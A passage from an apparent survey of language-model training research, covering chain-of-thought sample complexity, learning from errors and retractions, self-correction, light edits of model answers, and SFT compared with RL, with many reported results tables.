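The results so far assume that the steps follow from the prompt with certainty, while a language model samples its tokens at random. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, analyse chains of *M* random steps in which each token is 0 or 1. The learner has to estimate the probability that the last token is 1, and its error is the average KL divergence between the true probability and its estimate. They prove that, for a success probability of two-thirds,

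$$m_{e2e}(\varepsilon) \le \frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\left(1 + m_{CoT}(\varepsilon/24)\right)$$

where *m_e2e* is the number of examples needed with answers alone and *m_CoT* the number needed with full chains. Suppose that chains have 10 steps, the permitted error is 0.1, and a learner with full chains needs 1,000 examples to reach an error of 0.1/24. The factor 40*M*/ε is then 4,000, so about 4 million answers are always enough. Chains can therefore reduce the number of examples by a factor of about 4,000 at most. The limit doubles if the chains are twice as long or the permitted error is half as large.

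This is the largest possible saving, not a typical one, although Doron-Arad and colleagues construct sets of rules for which the saving does grow in proportion to *M*/ε. The inequality also holds the learner with chains to an accuracy standard 24 times stricter than the learner without them. At equal accuracy, the saving can be arbitrarily large for rules designed around one particular level of error.

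In the proof, the learner takes a set of prompts, fills in the missing steps in every possible way, and trains once on each version. One version must match the true steps, so one of the resulting predictors must be good. The learner then uses further answers to combine the predictors into one that is nearly as accurate as the good one. For *n* prompts with *M* steps each, there are 2^(*nM*) versions, but the number of answers needed to combine their predictors grows only with the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to *nM*. The method needs relatively few examples, but the computation is infeasible. With 1,000 prompts and 10 steps, it would have to train 2^10,000 times.

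### When steps make learning feasible

A learner may thus have enough answers to identify the right rule and still have no practical way to find it. The standard example is parity. Somebody secretly selects some positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd and 0 otherwise. A fixed share of the answers, chosen at random, are wrong. With 100 positions there are 2^100 possible selections. A general bound in Doron-Arad and colleagues' paper implies that about 2,080 examples are still enough to reach an error of 0.1, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the selection from noisy answers, and much of cryptography and learning theory relies on the assumption that none exists.

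Parity is hard to learn because the answer doesn't correlate with the bit at any single position. Suppose the secret selection has three positions and the bits are random. Whether the first selected bit is 0 or 1, the total of the three is odd half the time. A learner that examines positions one by one therefore can't tell which are in the selection, even if every answer it sees is correct.

Doron-Arad and colleagues break parity into a chain of easier questions, asking whether at least one of the selected bits is a one, whether at least two are, whether at least three are, and so on. If the string is 1 0 1 1 0 and the first, third and fifth positions are selected, two selected bits are ones, so the chain is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these numbers gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, the correct parity. Unlike the final answer, the steps give clues about single positions.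 With three selected bits, the answer to "at least two?" is yes 75% of the time when the first selected bit is 1, and 25% of the time when it is 0.

Each step depends on a weighted sum of earlier bits, and standard optimisation methods can find suitable weights efficiently when the learner sees the whole chain. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that a learner given full chains can learn this whole class of rules in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If noisy parity is as hard as most researchers believe, no method can learn the whole class in polynomial time from answers alone.

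Sorting is very different because each pointer in the answer already links a number to the one directly before it. A network can learn a good deal from such an answer without seeing how the algorithm reached it, which may be one reason hints so often added little.

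## Leaving mistakes and their corrections in the training text

The traces in those experiments contained only correct steps. A developer could instead train a model on solutions in which somebody takes a wrong step, notices it and goes back. The model might then learn to make the mistake as well as to correct it, as the towel-folding robot in RePO-VLA seems to have done. But a model trained only on perfect solutions has no examples of what to do after a mistake, which is the covariate shift that DAgger addresses.

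### Errors and retractions in synthetic maths

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems. A typical problem defines some quantities in terms of others. For example, each dance studio has 17 daypacks, each film studio has 13 backpacks, and the number of film studios at Central High is the sum of the two. The solution works out one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (so 17 + 13 = 7), which keeps the sums easy, so the hard part is choosing what to compute next. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

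The program could insert this mistake before any sentence of a solution. With probability *p*, it inserted a reference to a quantity that the solution could not yet compute, followed by a special token meaning "go back". Another error could then follow with the same probability, so two errors in a row occurred with probability *p*². With *p* at 0.5, the text contained about one retracted error for every correct step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their text trained on fewer problems.

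A solution counted as right only if every step was right. The table gives results for problems with the question after the description, and an average over 30 test sets that also includes problems with the question first.

| Chance of an error before each step | 15 operations (trained on up to 15) | 23 operations (trained on up to 15) | 32 operations (trained on up to 21) | Average of all tests |
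|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% |

Error-free text already gave nearly perfect results on problems no longer than those in training. The benefit of including mistakes and their corrections appeared on longer problems, where a solution has more places to go wrong. Each figure is the best of two training runs and two ways of generating answers, so differences of a point or two mean little. The tests measure generalisation only to longer problems, which follow the same rules and use the same wording as those in training.

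### Whether the model repeats the errors

The models mostly did not repeat the errors. With *p* at 0.2, the training text had about one error for every four correct steps, but the model retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem, even on long problems. With *p* at 0.5, it retracted two to four steps per problem. The solutions still contained hardly any unnecessary steps.

The reason is that the errors were varied. Suppose that two quantities are ready to compute and eight are not, and that *p* is 0.5. The text then continues with each right quantity 25% of the time and with each wrong one about 6%. Ye and colleagues tested the model by having it write the most probable continuation or search among a few probable ones, which favours a right quantity. A model that sampled at random from the same probabilities would presumably make errors about as often as they appear in its training text. If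 the text had repeated one error, that error could have become the most probable continuation. A robot's failed grasps may resemble one another more than these random errors do, which could be one reason the robot copied them.

Ye and colleagues also tried keeping the errors in the text but leaving them out of the loss, so the model wasn't trained to write them. This made little difference for models trained from scratch. With *p* at 0.5, average accuracy was 97.7% when the loss excluded the errors and 97.5% when it included them.

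The quality of the errors mattered more. Real solutions do not come with a program that can generate true mistakes, so Ye and colleagues tested a substitute that was easier to produce, using a step from later in the same solution as the "error". Some of these steps were already computable and therefore not errors. At a rate of 0.1, the fake errors worked about as well as real ones, with an average of 95.5%. At 0.5, the average fell to 74.6%, far below the result for error-free text. At that rate, the text was full of retractions of steps that the solution needed, some of which had been correct where they stood.

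### Learning it in pretraining or afterwards

Noticing an error was much easier than correcting it. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a model that had learned from error-free text. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. They then had the model go back and try again whenever the classifier detected an error. This raised accuracy on problems with 23 operations from 78% to only about 80%, while training on retractions raised it to as much as 95%.

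The next experiment took a model pretrained on error-free text and fine-tuned it on text with retractions (*p* = 0.2). Most of the runs used LoRA, a common method that takes little compute. It freezes the model's parameters and trains small matrices added to some of them.

| Training | Average of all tests |
|---|---|
| Error-free pretraining only | 91.8% |
| Then the smallest LoRA, with errors in the loss | 85.2% |
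| Then the smallest LoRA, with errors left out of the loss | 90.5% |
| Then the best LoRA setting | 92.9% |
| Then fine-tuning of all parameters | 96.9% |
| Pretraining on retractions from the start | 96.2% |

Fine-tuning with the smallest LoRA made the model worse, and leaving the errors out of the loss undid most of the damage, so the worry about learning from mistakes was justified in that case. Even the best setting gained only about a point. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but it required as much text as pretraining had.

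Ye and colleagues conclude that retractions belong in pretraining and advise against teaching error correction by fine-tuning. Their results support the narrower conclusion that correction seems to require more changes throughout the network than LoRA allows. The amount of data cannot fully explain LoRA's shortfall, because on the easier set of problems LoRA used as many tokens as pretraining did and still fell short. The models were also very small and had trained only on these problems, while a large model's pretraining text probably includes some people correcting themselves.

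### Wrong solutions with explained corrections

A developer can also show a model mistakes without training it to write them. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) put the wrong solution in the prompt and used a correction as the target. GPT-4 wrote the corrections, each of which identified the first wrong step, explained the error and continued the solution correctly from there. The wrong solutions came from several models, including GPT-4. The researchers kept only corrections that reached the right answer. When they checked 50 by hand, they rated 35 excellent, 11 good and 4 poor.

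For GSM8K, the school maths problems that DeepMind's researchers used, this produced 12,523 corrections, which An and colleagues mixed with about 32,000 ordinary solutions. In the tests, the students solved new problems without writing corrections, so the experiment measured whether practice at correcting other models improves a student's first attempts.

Training on corrections as well as ordinary solutions gave all five student models slightly higher scores on all five tests than training on the ordinary solutions alone, with gains of between 0.3 and 4.6 points. The largest general-purpose student, LLaMA-2-70B, went from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K. It also gained 1.3 and 1.5 points on two tests that used other collections of maths word problems, with no training data of their own.

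Part of this gain came from more data. When An and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B extra ordinary solutions to match the number of training tokens, it reached 82.1%, so the corrections accounted for 1.4 of the 2.1 points. That is about 18 of the 1,319 test questions, or roughly one standard error if one treats the two scores as independent. An and colleagues also reported each student's highest test score among 20 saved versions. The pattern across students is better evidence than any single score. With equal numbers of examples, corrections helped four of the five students, all but the smallest.

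Omitting the explanation or the corrected solution from the corrections clearly lowered LLaMA-2-70B's score. Omitting the label for the wrong step had less effect, probably because the explanation already identified that step. An and colleagues also compared the probabilities that students gave to wrong and right solutions of the same problems. Students trained with corrections favoured the right solutions more strongly than students trained on solutions alone. The comparison used mistakes from the training pairs, so it is little evidence of how students would treat new mistakes, but there was no sign that they had learned to imitate the ones in their training text.

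An and colleagues found a limit on competition maths like the one in Ye and colleagues' experiment. As they added corrections for newly generated questions, the student models improved substantially when training could change all the parameters, but only slightly when it used a version of LoRA.

### More attempts at correction, but no better ones

An and colleagues' tests never required the students to correct anything, so the results do not show whether the students had learned to correct their own work. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured self-correction directly in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* and varied the share of corrections in the training data.

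McKenzie and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's answers towards an unrelated topic by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations at every token. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training examples, each of which wandered off topic, admitted it and then gave a proper answer. One began to explain how to add fractions, drifted into Roman aqueducts, and restarted with "Wait, that's not quite right". The researchers excluded the off-topic passages from the training loss. They mixed these examples with normal answers in nine proportions, from 10% to 90%, and collected about 1,400 answers from each trained model while steering it off topic. Another model judged whether the trained model had restarted and whether its last attempt was better than its first.

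The share of answers with a successful correction is a product:

$$P(\text{successful correction}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

As the share of correction examples rose, the student tried to correct itself steadily more often, but the proportion of attempts that succeeded stayed flat. For example, if attempts rose from 2% to 10% of answers and half succeeded at both levels, successful corrections would rise from 1% to 5% even if the student were no better at correcting itself. Prompting had a similar effect on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Telling it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half succeeded with or without the instruction.

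The training text helps explain this. To reproduce it, the student had to learn to follow an off-topic passage with an apology and a restart. Next came a good answer to the question, which the student could learn to write without working out what had gone wrong. It could therefore learn the form of a correction without learning how to correct a mistake.

Steering may also have limited the success of corrections, since it continued during the second attempt. When McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B an off-topic opening without steering, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. They tried only one training recipe, using LoRA, and never trained the student while steering it. The training examples answered the same 38 questions as the tests, so the success rate did not rise even on familiar questions.

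*First Try Matters* (2025), a study of maths reasoning, found much the same without any steering. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep writing to check it. The study compared training sets with different shares of checks that corrected a wrong answer rather than confirmed a right one. The resulting models differed in accuracy by at most 1.7%, and those trained on more corrections were no more likely to correct a wrong answer. Training improved reasoning mainly by making the first answer right more often, which is also where An and colleagues found their gain.

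### Corrections for mistakes the student no longer makes

A correction may also teach too little because it addresses the wrong mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, the competition problems that OpenAI's labellers had marked. The model answered each problem, was told there might be an error, and answered again without being told whether its first answer was right.

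Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own earlier attempts in two ways. The first kept only the cases in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The second paired the model's wrong solutions with right ones for the same problems. Each method also had a version that added examples in which both answers were right.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
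|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right–right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong–right pairs, plus right–right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The second score is the first score plus the answers made right, minus the answers made wrong. The paired examples improved it almost entirely by greatly reducing the share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. The share where it changed a wrong answer to a right one rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%. With right–right examples added to the pairs, the second attempt no longer changed whether any answer was right.

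As a student model trained, Kumar and colleagues then tested how well it corrected two sets of first attempts, a fixed set from the original model and the student's own. On the fixed set, the student corrected more and more mistakes, even for problems outside the training set. Its correction rate on its own attempts fell substantially, so what it had learned carried over to new problems but not to new mistakes.

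The mistakes corrected in the training text differ from those the student makes later because training changes what it gets wrong. If a student has trained on many corrections of 17 × 4 = 58 and no longer makes that slip, those corrections are little help with the other kinds of errors it still makes. Mistakes from a different model may not match the student's even before training. The training data also tends to omit mistakes the corrector can't fix. When An and colleagues had GPT-4 correct mistakes on MATH, it reached the right answer for 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's mistakes but only 8.0% of its own, so most of the hardest mistakes were left out.

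This may also explain why retractions worked so well in Ye and colleagues' synthetic problems. Their program drew errors at random from all the quantities that could not yet be computed, so the training text covered the mistakes the model was most likely to make.

To fix this, Kumar and colleagues used RL to train the student on mistakes it was currently making. The first stage rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that the student wouldn't just perfect its first answer and repeat it. The second stage rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for improving between them. On MATH, the original model lost 11.2 points between its first and second attempts, while the trained model gained about 4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Much of that improvement again came from no longer losing points on the second attempt.

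Later work supports this. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tuned models on their own critiques, filtered by whether they led to the right answer, and then used RL to reward effective reflection. It reports higher accuracy and better self-correction, but models with about 1.5 billion parameters gained little. The filtering requires problems with known answers, and the trained models sometimes tried to correct steps that were already right.

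## Human-written answers against light edits of the model's own

A corrector who works from the student's current answers fixes mistakes the student still makes, but must decide how much of each answer to keep. In the multiplication example, one person might change 58 to 68 and 398 to 408 and leave the rest alone, while another might write a new solution that is also correct. Several experiments suggest that small language models usually learn more from text that resembles their own, which favours the light edit. But most of these experiments compare texts by different writers, so it is hard to separate the effect of familiar wording from that of better content.

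### Why wording adds to the loss

SFT trains the student on every token of a target, including tokens unrelated to the mistake. Suppose the student wrote "17 × 4 = 58" and two correctors replace this line in different ways. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Target | Probability the student gives each token | Total loss | Share of the loss from the "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 4 = 68 | "17" 0.9, "×" 0.95, "4" 0.9, "=" 0.95, "6" 0.2, "8" 0.9 | 2.03 | 79% |
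| Four seventeens make 68 | "Four" 0.02, "seventeens" 0.05, "make" 0.1, "6" 0.2, "8" 0.9 | 10.93 | 15% |

Most of the loss on the light edit comes from the corrected digit, whereas 84% of the loss on the rewrite comes from the three words before that digit, which correct nothing. Training on the rewrite therefore changes the student's style along with its arithmetic. Larger departures from a model's own output also tend to cause more forgetting.

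Researchers usually measure how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the target. A model certain of every token would give a perplexity of 1. The light edit has a perplexity of 1.4 and the rewrite 8.9.

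Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that some demonstrated tokens are noise, and that SFT fits these as closely as the rest.

But text with a high loss can also be worth learning. A solution that starts from 25 × 17 is improbable partly because it uses a method the student would not have used. If that method is better, the student has to learn those improbable tokens. A light edit can't teach the new method because it only corrects the student's existing one.

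### Solutions by people and by a larger model

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns more from familiar solutions even when they are wrong. Their main student model, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters), trained either on the 7,500 human-written solutions that come with the MATH competition problems or on solutions by Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model of the same family. The larger model's solutions formed two sets, 5,809 with the right final answer and 6,076 with a wrong one. Nobody had looked at the student's own attempts, so all of these solutions were demonstrations, not corrections.

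The researchers also had the larger model write solutions that were flawed throughout, and mixed these with its correct ones. In one flawed solution, the model found the number of lemons per gallon of lemonade and then multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons. The table gives the student's best accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Training solutions | Loss at the start of training | Accuracy |
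|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.86 | 17% |
| Larger model, right final answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Larger model, wrong final answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| Larger model, 25% flawed throughout | 0.55 | 18% |
| Larger model, 50% flawed throughout | 0.59 | 14% |
| Larger model, 75% flawed throughout | 0.58 | 12% |
| Larger model, all flawed throughout | 0.59 | 8% |

Before any training, the student solved 12% of the problems, or 17% with four worked examples in its prompt. So training on thousands of human solutions did no better than showing it four examples. The first three rows kept the same order when Chandra and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, with averages of 16.2%, 22.3% and 18.3%.

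The solutions with wrong final answers were better than those answers suggest. The researchers read ten of them and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning. The deliberately flawed solutions are a better test of how far familiarity can make up for errors. All the larger model's sets started with nearly the same loss, but accuracy ranged from 23% to 8%, which is below the untrained student's score. Correctness therefore mattered a great deal when the texts were equally familiar.

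To separate the wording of the human solutions from their content, the researchers had the 27B model paraphrase them while keeping the same logical steps. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. With a 9B student, it rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% that this student reached with the larger model's own correct solutions. However, the paraphrases were barely more familiar than the originals (perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87), so something else may explain part of the gain. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase adds a last line that gives the final answer in the format the test prompt requests.

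The larger model's solutions may also be better training material. Chandra and colleagues trained students on their own correct answers too, which removes this advantage. Gemma-2-2B then reached 19%, so most of its six-point gain over human solutions seems to have depended on the larger model, although its own answers covered only 1,295 problems. Llama-3.1-8B reached 23% with its own answers, 22% with the 27B model's and 19% with the human ones, so its gain did not depend on a stronger model. A third student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 53% of the problems before this training and 56% after training on human solutions, and no set of model-written solutions beat that.

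*Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained Qwen3 student models to cover the main arguments of a legal opinion. The students learned more from summaries by Qwen3-14B than from those by GPT-5-mini or experts, and the ranking matched how familiar each kind of summary was to the students before training. Training on expert summaries did the most damage to the largest student, which had started with the strongest abilities.

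### Changing as little as possible

In an earlier experiment, Ren, Wu and Liu tested light edits of a student model's own answers (*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, 2024). The student answered each training question. Correct answers became training targets as they were, and GPT-4 fixed the wrong ones, keeping the correct parts and changing as few words as possible. The students were Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, both small and old by current standards, and most of the datasets had 1,000 training questions. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on new questions of the same kind.

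| Training answers | GSM8K | MATH algebra | Common-sense questions | MBPP (code) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4's own | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Light edits of Mistral's answers | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% | 35.4% | 40.9% |
| Light edits of Llama's answers | 54.7% | 29.7% | 70.9% | 36.4% | 42.7% |

Light edits did better than human-written answers on every task and about as well as answers that GPT-4 wrote from scratch. The edited answers averaged 134 tokens, compared with 165 for GPT-4's, so extra detail does not explain the edits' success. Edits of Llama's answers worked nearly as well for Mistral as edits of its own, so it seems not to have mattered much which model's mistakes were corrected.

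Ren and colleagues ran two other conditions that allow a more direct comparison between an edit and a replacement. In both, Mistral trained on its own correct answers to the questions it could solve within five tries. The conditions differed in how they handled the remaining questions.

| Target when the student's answer was wrong | GSM8K | MATH algebra | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
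| None (question left out) | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
| Human-written answer | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4's light edit | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% |

On algebra, adding human solutions for the problems Mistral had failed made Mistral slightly worse, while light edits helped on all three tasks. The two conditions are not fully comparable, because the light-edit condition gave Mistral only one try at each question. The edits also came from GPT-4 rather than a person, so the comparison cannot show whether people's light edits would have worked as well.

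Another experiment used the same writer for both training sets. GPT-4 answered each question and then paraphrased its answer, and the researchers put the version with lower perplexity in one set and the other version in the second. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra with the lower-perplexity set (perplexity 2.10) and 23.1% with the higher-perplexity set (4.66). The lower-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons across two writers, two students and three tasks, though once by only a tenth of a point. This is stronger evidence for the effect of wording than the paraphrase test in *Shape of Thought*, because the difference in perplexity is much larger. However, a paraphrase may still be less clear than the original or introduce a mistake.

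Mistral could improve human solutions as training data by rewriting them without help from a stronger model. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.4% to 51.0%, although only the 74% of rewrites that kept the right answer went into the training set. On algebra, only 24% of rewrites kept the right answer. When both training sets covered the same 240 problems, accuracy was 19.6% with the rewrites and 17.4% with the human originals.

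#### Results on other tasks

Ren and colleagues also tested students on tasks they had not trained on. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training on something else.

| Student | Trained on | Untrained | Human answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | MATH algebra | 41.3% | 26.4% | 55.3% |
| Mistral | Common-sense questions | 41.3% | 25.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama | MATH algebra | 35.0% | 36.0% | 35.0% |
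| Llama | Common-sense questions | 35.0% | 13.2% | 37.9% |

In three of the four cases, human answers greatly reduced an ability the student already had, while GPT-4's answers preserved or improved it. The human algebra solutions were about half as long as GPT-4's, so Mistral may have lost accuracy because it learned to show less working. But length can't be the only reason for the difference. When GPT-4 expanded the human solutions, keeping their wording where it could, they became longer than its own. Mistral still reached only 22.3% on algebra with the expanded solutions, compared with 30.2% with GPT-4's own.

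These figures are for answers that GPT-4 wrote from scratch, so they are only indirect evidence in favour of light edits. Ren and colleagues also mention that Llama did noticeably better on other tasks after training on light edits of its own code than after training on light edits of Mistral's.

The method also depends on a capable editor. GPT-4 often failed to correct the student's answer, and the edited version could still be wrong.

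### Human comments and the model's own repairs

A person need not write the edit at all. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), people explained what was wrong with a program and a model made the repair. The student was CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an early code model, and the tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The method, imitation learning from language feedback, had four stages:

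1. The student wrote 30 programs for each task, and the researchers kept the tasks on which all 30 failed.
2. For each of these tasks, a person chose a program that looked easy to fix and described the fault and its remedy. For a program that should have added every other number in a list but added them all, the comment recommended taking every second element before summing.
3. A second copy of the student, trained on 44 human examples of turning such comments into repairs, rewrote the programs.
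4. The original student trained on 78 rewritten programs that passed all the tests. It saw only the task descriptions, without the failed programs or the comments.

The table shows how often one attempt passed the tests on 100 new tasks.

| Training programs | Passed |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| The model's repairs, guided by human comments | 36% |
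| The same, with InstructGPT writing comments and repairs | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

The student's score rose from 26% before training to 36% after. The paper's headline figure, a rise from 22% to 36%, uses the score after training on the reference solutions as its baseline.

The three-point lead over human repairs is small for a test of 100 tasks, and it disappeared when the student had ten attempts at each (68% for both). It also doesn't show that light edits beat rewrites, because the human repairs were light edits too. Chen and colleagues asked people to copy the student's program and make the fewest changes that would pass the tests. The more relevant comparison is between these repairs and the reference solutions. Both sets contained correct programs for the same 78 tasks, but the student scored 33% after training on the repairs and 22% after training on the reference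 solutions.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing human edits with independent answers. The reference solutions included more programs to which the student assigned very low probability. This fits the familiarity explanation, although the perplexities of the three sets looked broadly similar. The repairs also corrected the student's own mistakes.

InstructGPT's comments were more often wrong or irrelevant than people's, and they mentioned fewer of the faults. Using its comments on up to 200 tasks did not close the gap. Current models would probably write better comments, as Chen and colleagues expected. The human feedback was expensive. Each example with its repair took 27 minutes and cost $23, and the researchers left open whether the feedback would help with a different kind of programming task.

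### Marking the passages that people dislike

A long written answer can be good in some places and poor in others, so CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people correct such answers passage by passage. Four annotators read demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and two answers to each by Llama-3.1-8B. They highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong", and chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer.

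Llama then revised each answer from beginning to end, one disliked passage at a time, which turned 277 answers into 1,303 successive improvements. The main training method used pairs of texts and made the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The researchers compared several kinds of pair and also tried plain SFT on the final revisions. Annotators judged the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions, and the researchers converted these judgements into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

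| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final revisions | 1377 |
| Pairs of original answers, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first revision | 1525 |
| Original answer and its final revision | 1612 |
| Every revision and the one before it | 1634 |

Judges would prefer the model trained on successive revisions to the one trained on ranked answers about 73% of the time, based on their ratings of 1634 and 1465. Marking passages as well as ranking answers took people only 9% longer than ranking alone. The intermediate revisions added little. The model trained on them led the one trained on pairs of original and final answers by 22 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons and was not statistically significant. The final answer is itself the result of the light edits, so the experiment does not compare edits with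 answers written from scratch.

SFT on the revisions had no effect, even though Llama had written them and they should have been close to its usual output. SFT discards the disliked passages, and with only 277 answers, the contrast with those passages may have mattered more than having a good target.

CH-Wang and colleagues used new questions but did not report a test on a new kind of task. The 40 questions, and another 138 that a model judged with similar results, all tested the ability to answer a question from a document. They expect tutoring, advice or code to need different categories of feedback.

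### When better wording is not enough

Familiar wording helps less when the model needs to learn a new way of working. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried to turn Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model, one that tries out approaches and checks itself at length before answering. Volunteers with experience of maths competitions wrote detailed solutions to 50 hard problems and revised them three times. They first added headings such as "But wait...", then added simpler special cases, and finally put the steps in the order a person might discover them.

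| Training solutions (50 in each set) | Accuracy on 256 competition problems |
|---|---|
| Human-written, first version | 5.5% |
| Second version | 5.0% |
| Third version | 3.9% |
| Fourth version | 4.5% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the prompt |
| Written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model | 19.3% |

The volunteers' revisions brought no improvement. Editing by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, roughly doubled the score, but it was still far below the score with the reasoning model's solutions. Du and colleagues suspect that editing helped by making the style more consistent, since several people had written the originals. They did not measure perplexity, so it is uncertain whether familiarity played a role.

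The reasoning model's solutions remained effective without their ten most common reasoning phrases, such as "but wait" (18.7% accuracy), and solutions that reached wrong answers worked as well as right ones (21.2%). Du and colleagues attribute the effect to the structure of the solutions, which shows how the model explored a problem. An editor who kept most of a human solution could not easily add that structure, and light edits of a non-reasoning student model's answers would presumably have the same limitation.

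### Keeping the target but fitting it less strictly

More recent methods keep the human text but change how strictly the student has to match it. The usual training target gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1. *SoFT* (2026) instead uses the distribution closest to the original model's that gives this token at least a minimum probability. Suppose the demonstrated token is "make", the model gives it a probability of 0.1 and "equals" 0.6, and the minimum is 0.5. The new target gives "make" 0.5 and "equals" 0.33, whereas ordinary SFT would push "equals" towards zero. If "make" already had a probability of 0.5 or more, the target would be the same as the original model's distribution.

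*SoFT* applies the principle of least change to each token's probabilities instead of the words. It reports a score of 48.3% on a version of τ²-bench outside the training data, up from 20.7% for the original model. In its 8B experiments, ordinary SFT improved performance on the kinds of task in the training data but reduced it on others.

The method in *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) concentrates training on selected tokens. It scored 51.8% on 1,000 new maths problems from the same source as the training set, compared with 42.4% for ordinary SFT. Two other modified forms of SFT scored 50.8% and 50.5%.

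Softer targets have a drawback when the improbable token is the correction itself. In the invented example, the student gave "5" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2. With a minimum of 0.5, the new target would make the two digits equally likely, so the student could learn the target perfectly and still write 58 half the time.

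## Fixed demonstrations against practice with a reward

Even a softened target comes from a fixed text that somebody else wrote, whereas RL needs no target texts. Many researchers hold that SFT makes models memorise while RL makes them generalise. If so, correcting a model closely through SFT would prepare it poorly for new situations. But much of the evidence is about whether models retain old abilities, rather than whether they generalise to new kinds of task.

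### One hand of cards under two rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made the claim well known. It compared the two methods on a card game and on the street navigation task that Lambert described. In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value exactly once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand included at least one of these cards. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

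One hand in the paper is an ace (worth 1), a 3, a king and a 6. Under the training rule, a king counts as 10, and a solution is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. Under the test rule, a king counts as 13, so the same formula gives 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 33, and the model needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. A model that has learned to read the rule and then calculate may find it, but one that has learned that a king is 10 will write the first formula again and fail, because the hand no longer contains a 10.

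Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a short round of SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The SFT targets were expert answers. In RL, a program checked the model's formula, reported whether it was right and let the model try again, up to five times per hand. A correct formula earned 5 points, and a faulty one lost between 1 and 3. The table shows the share of hands solved in the card game and the share of correct steps in navigation, both under the unfamiliar rule.

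| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in words | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
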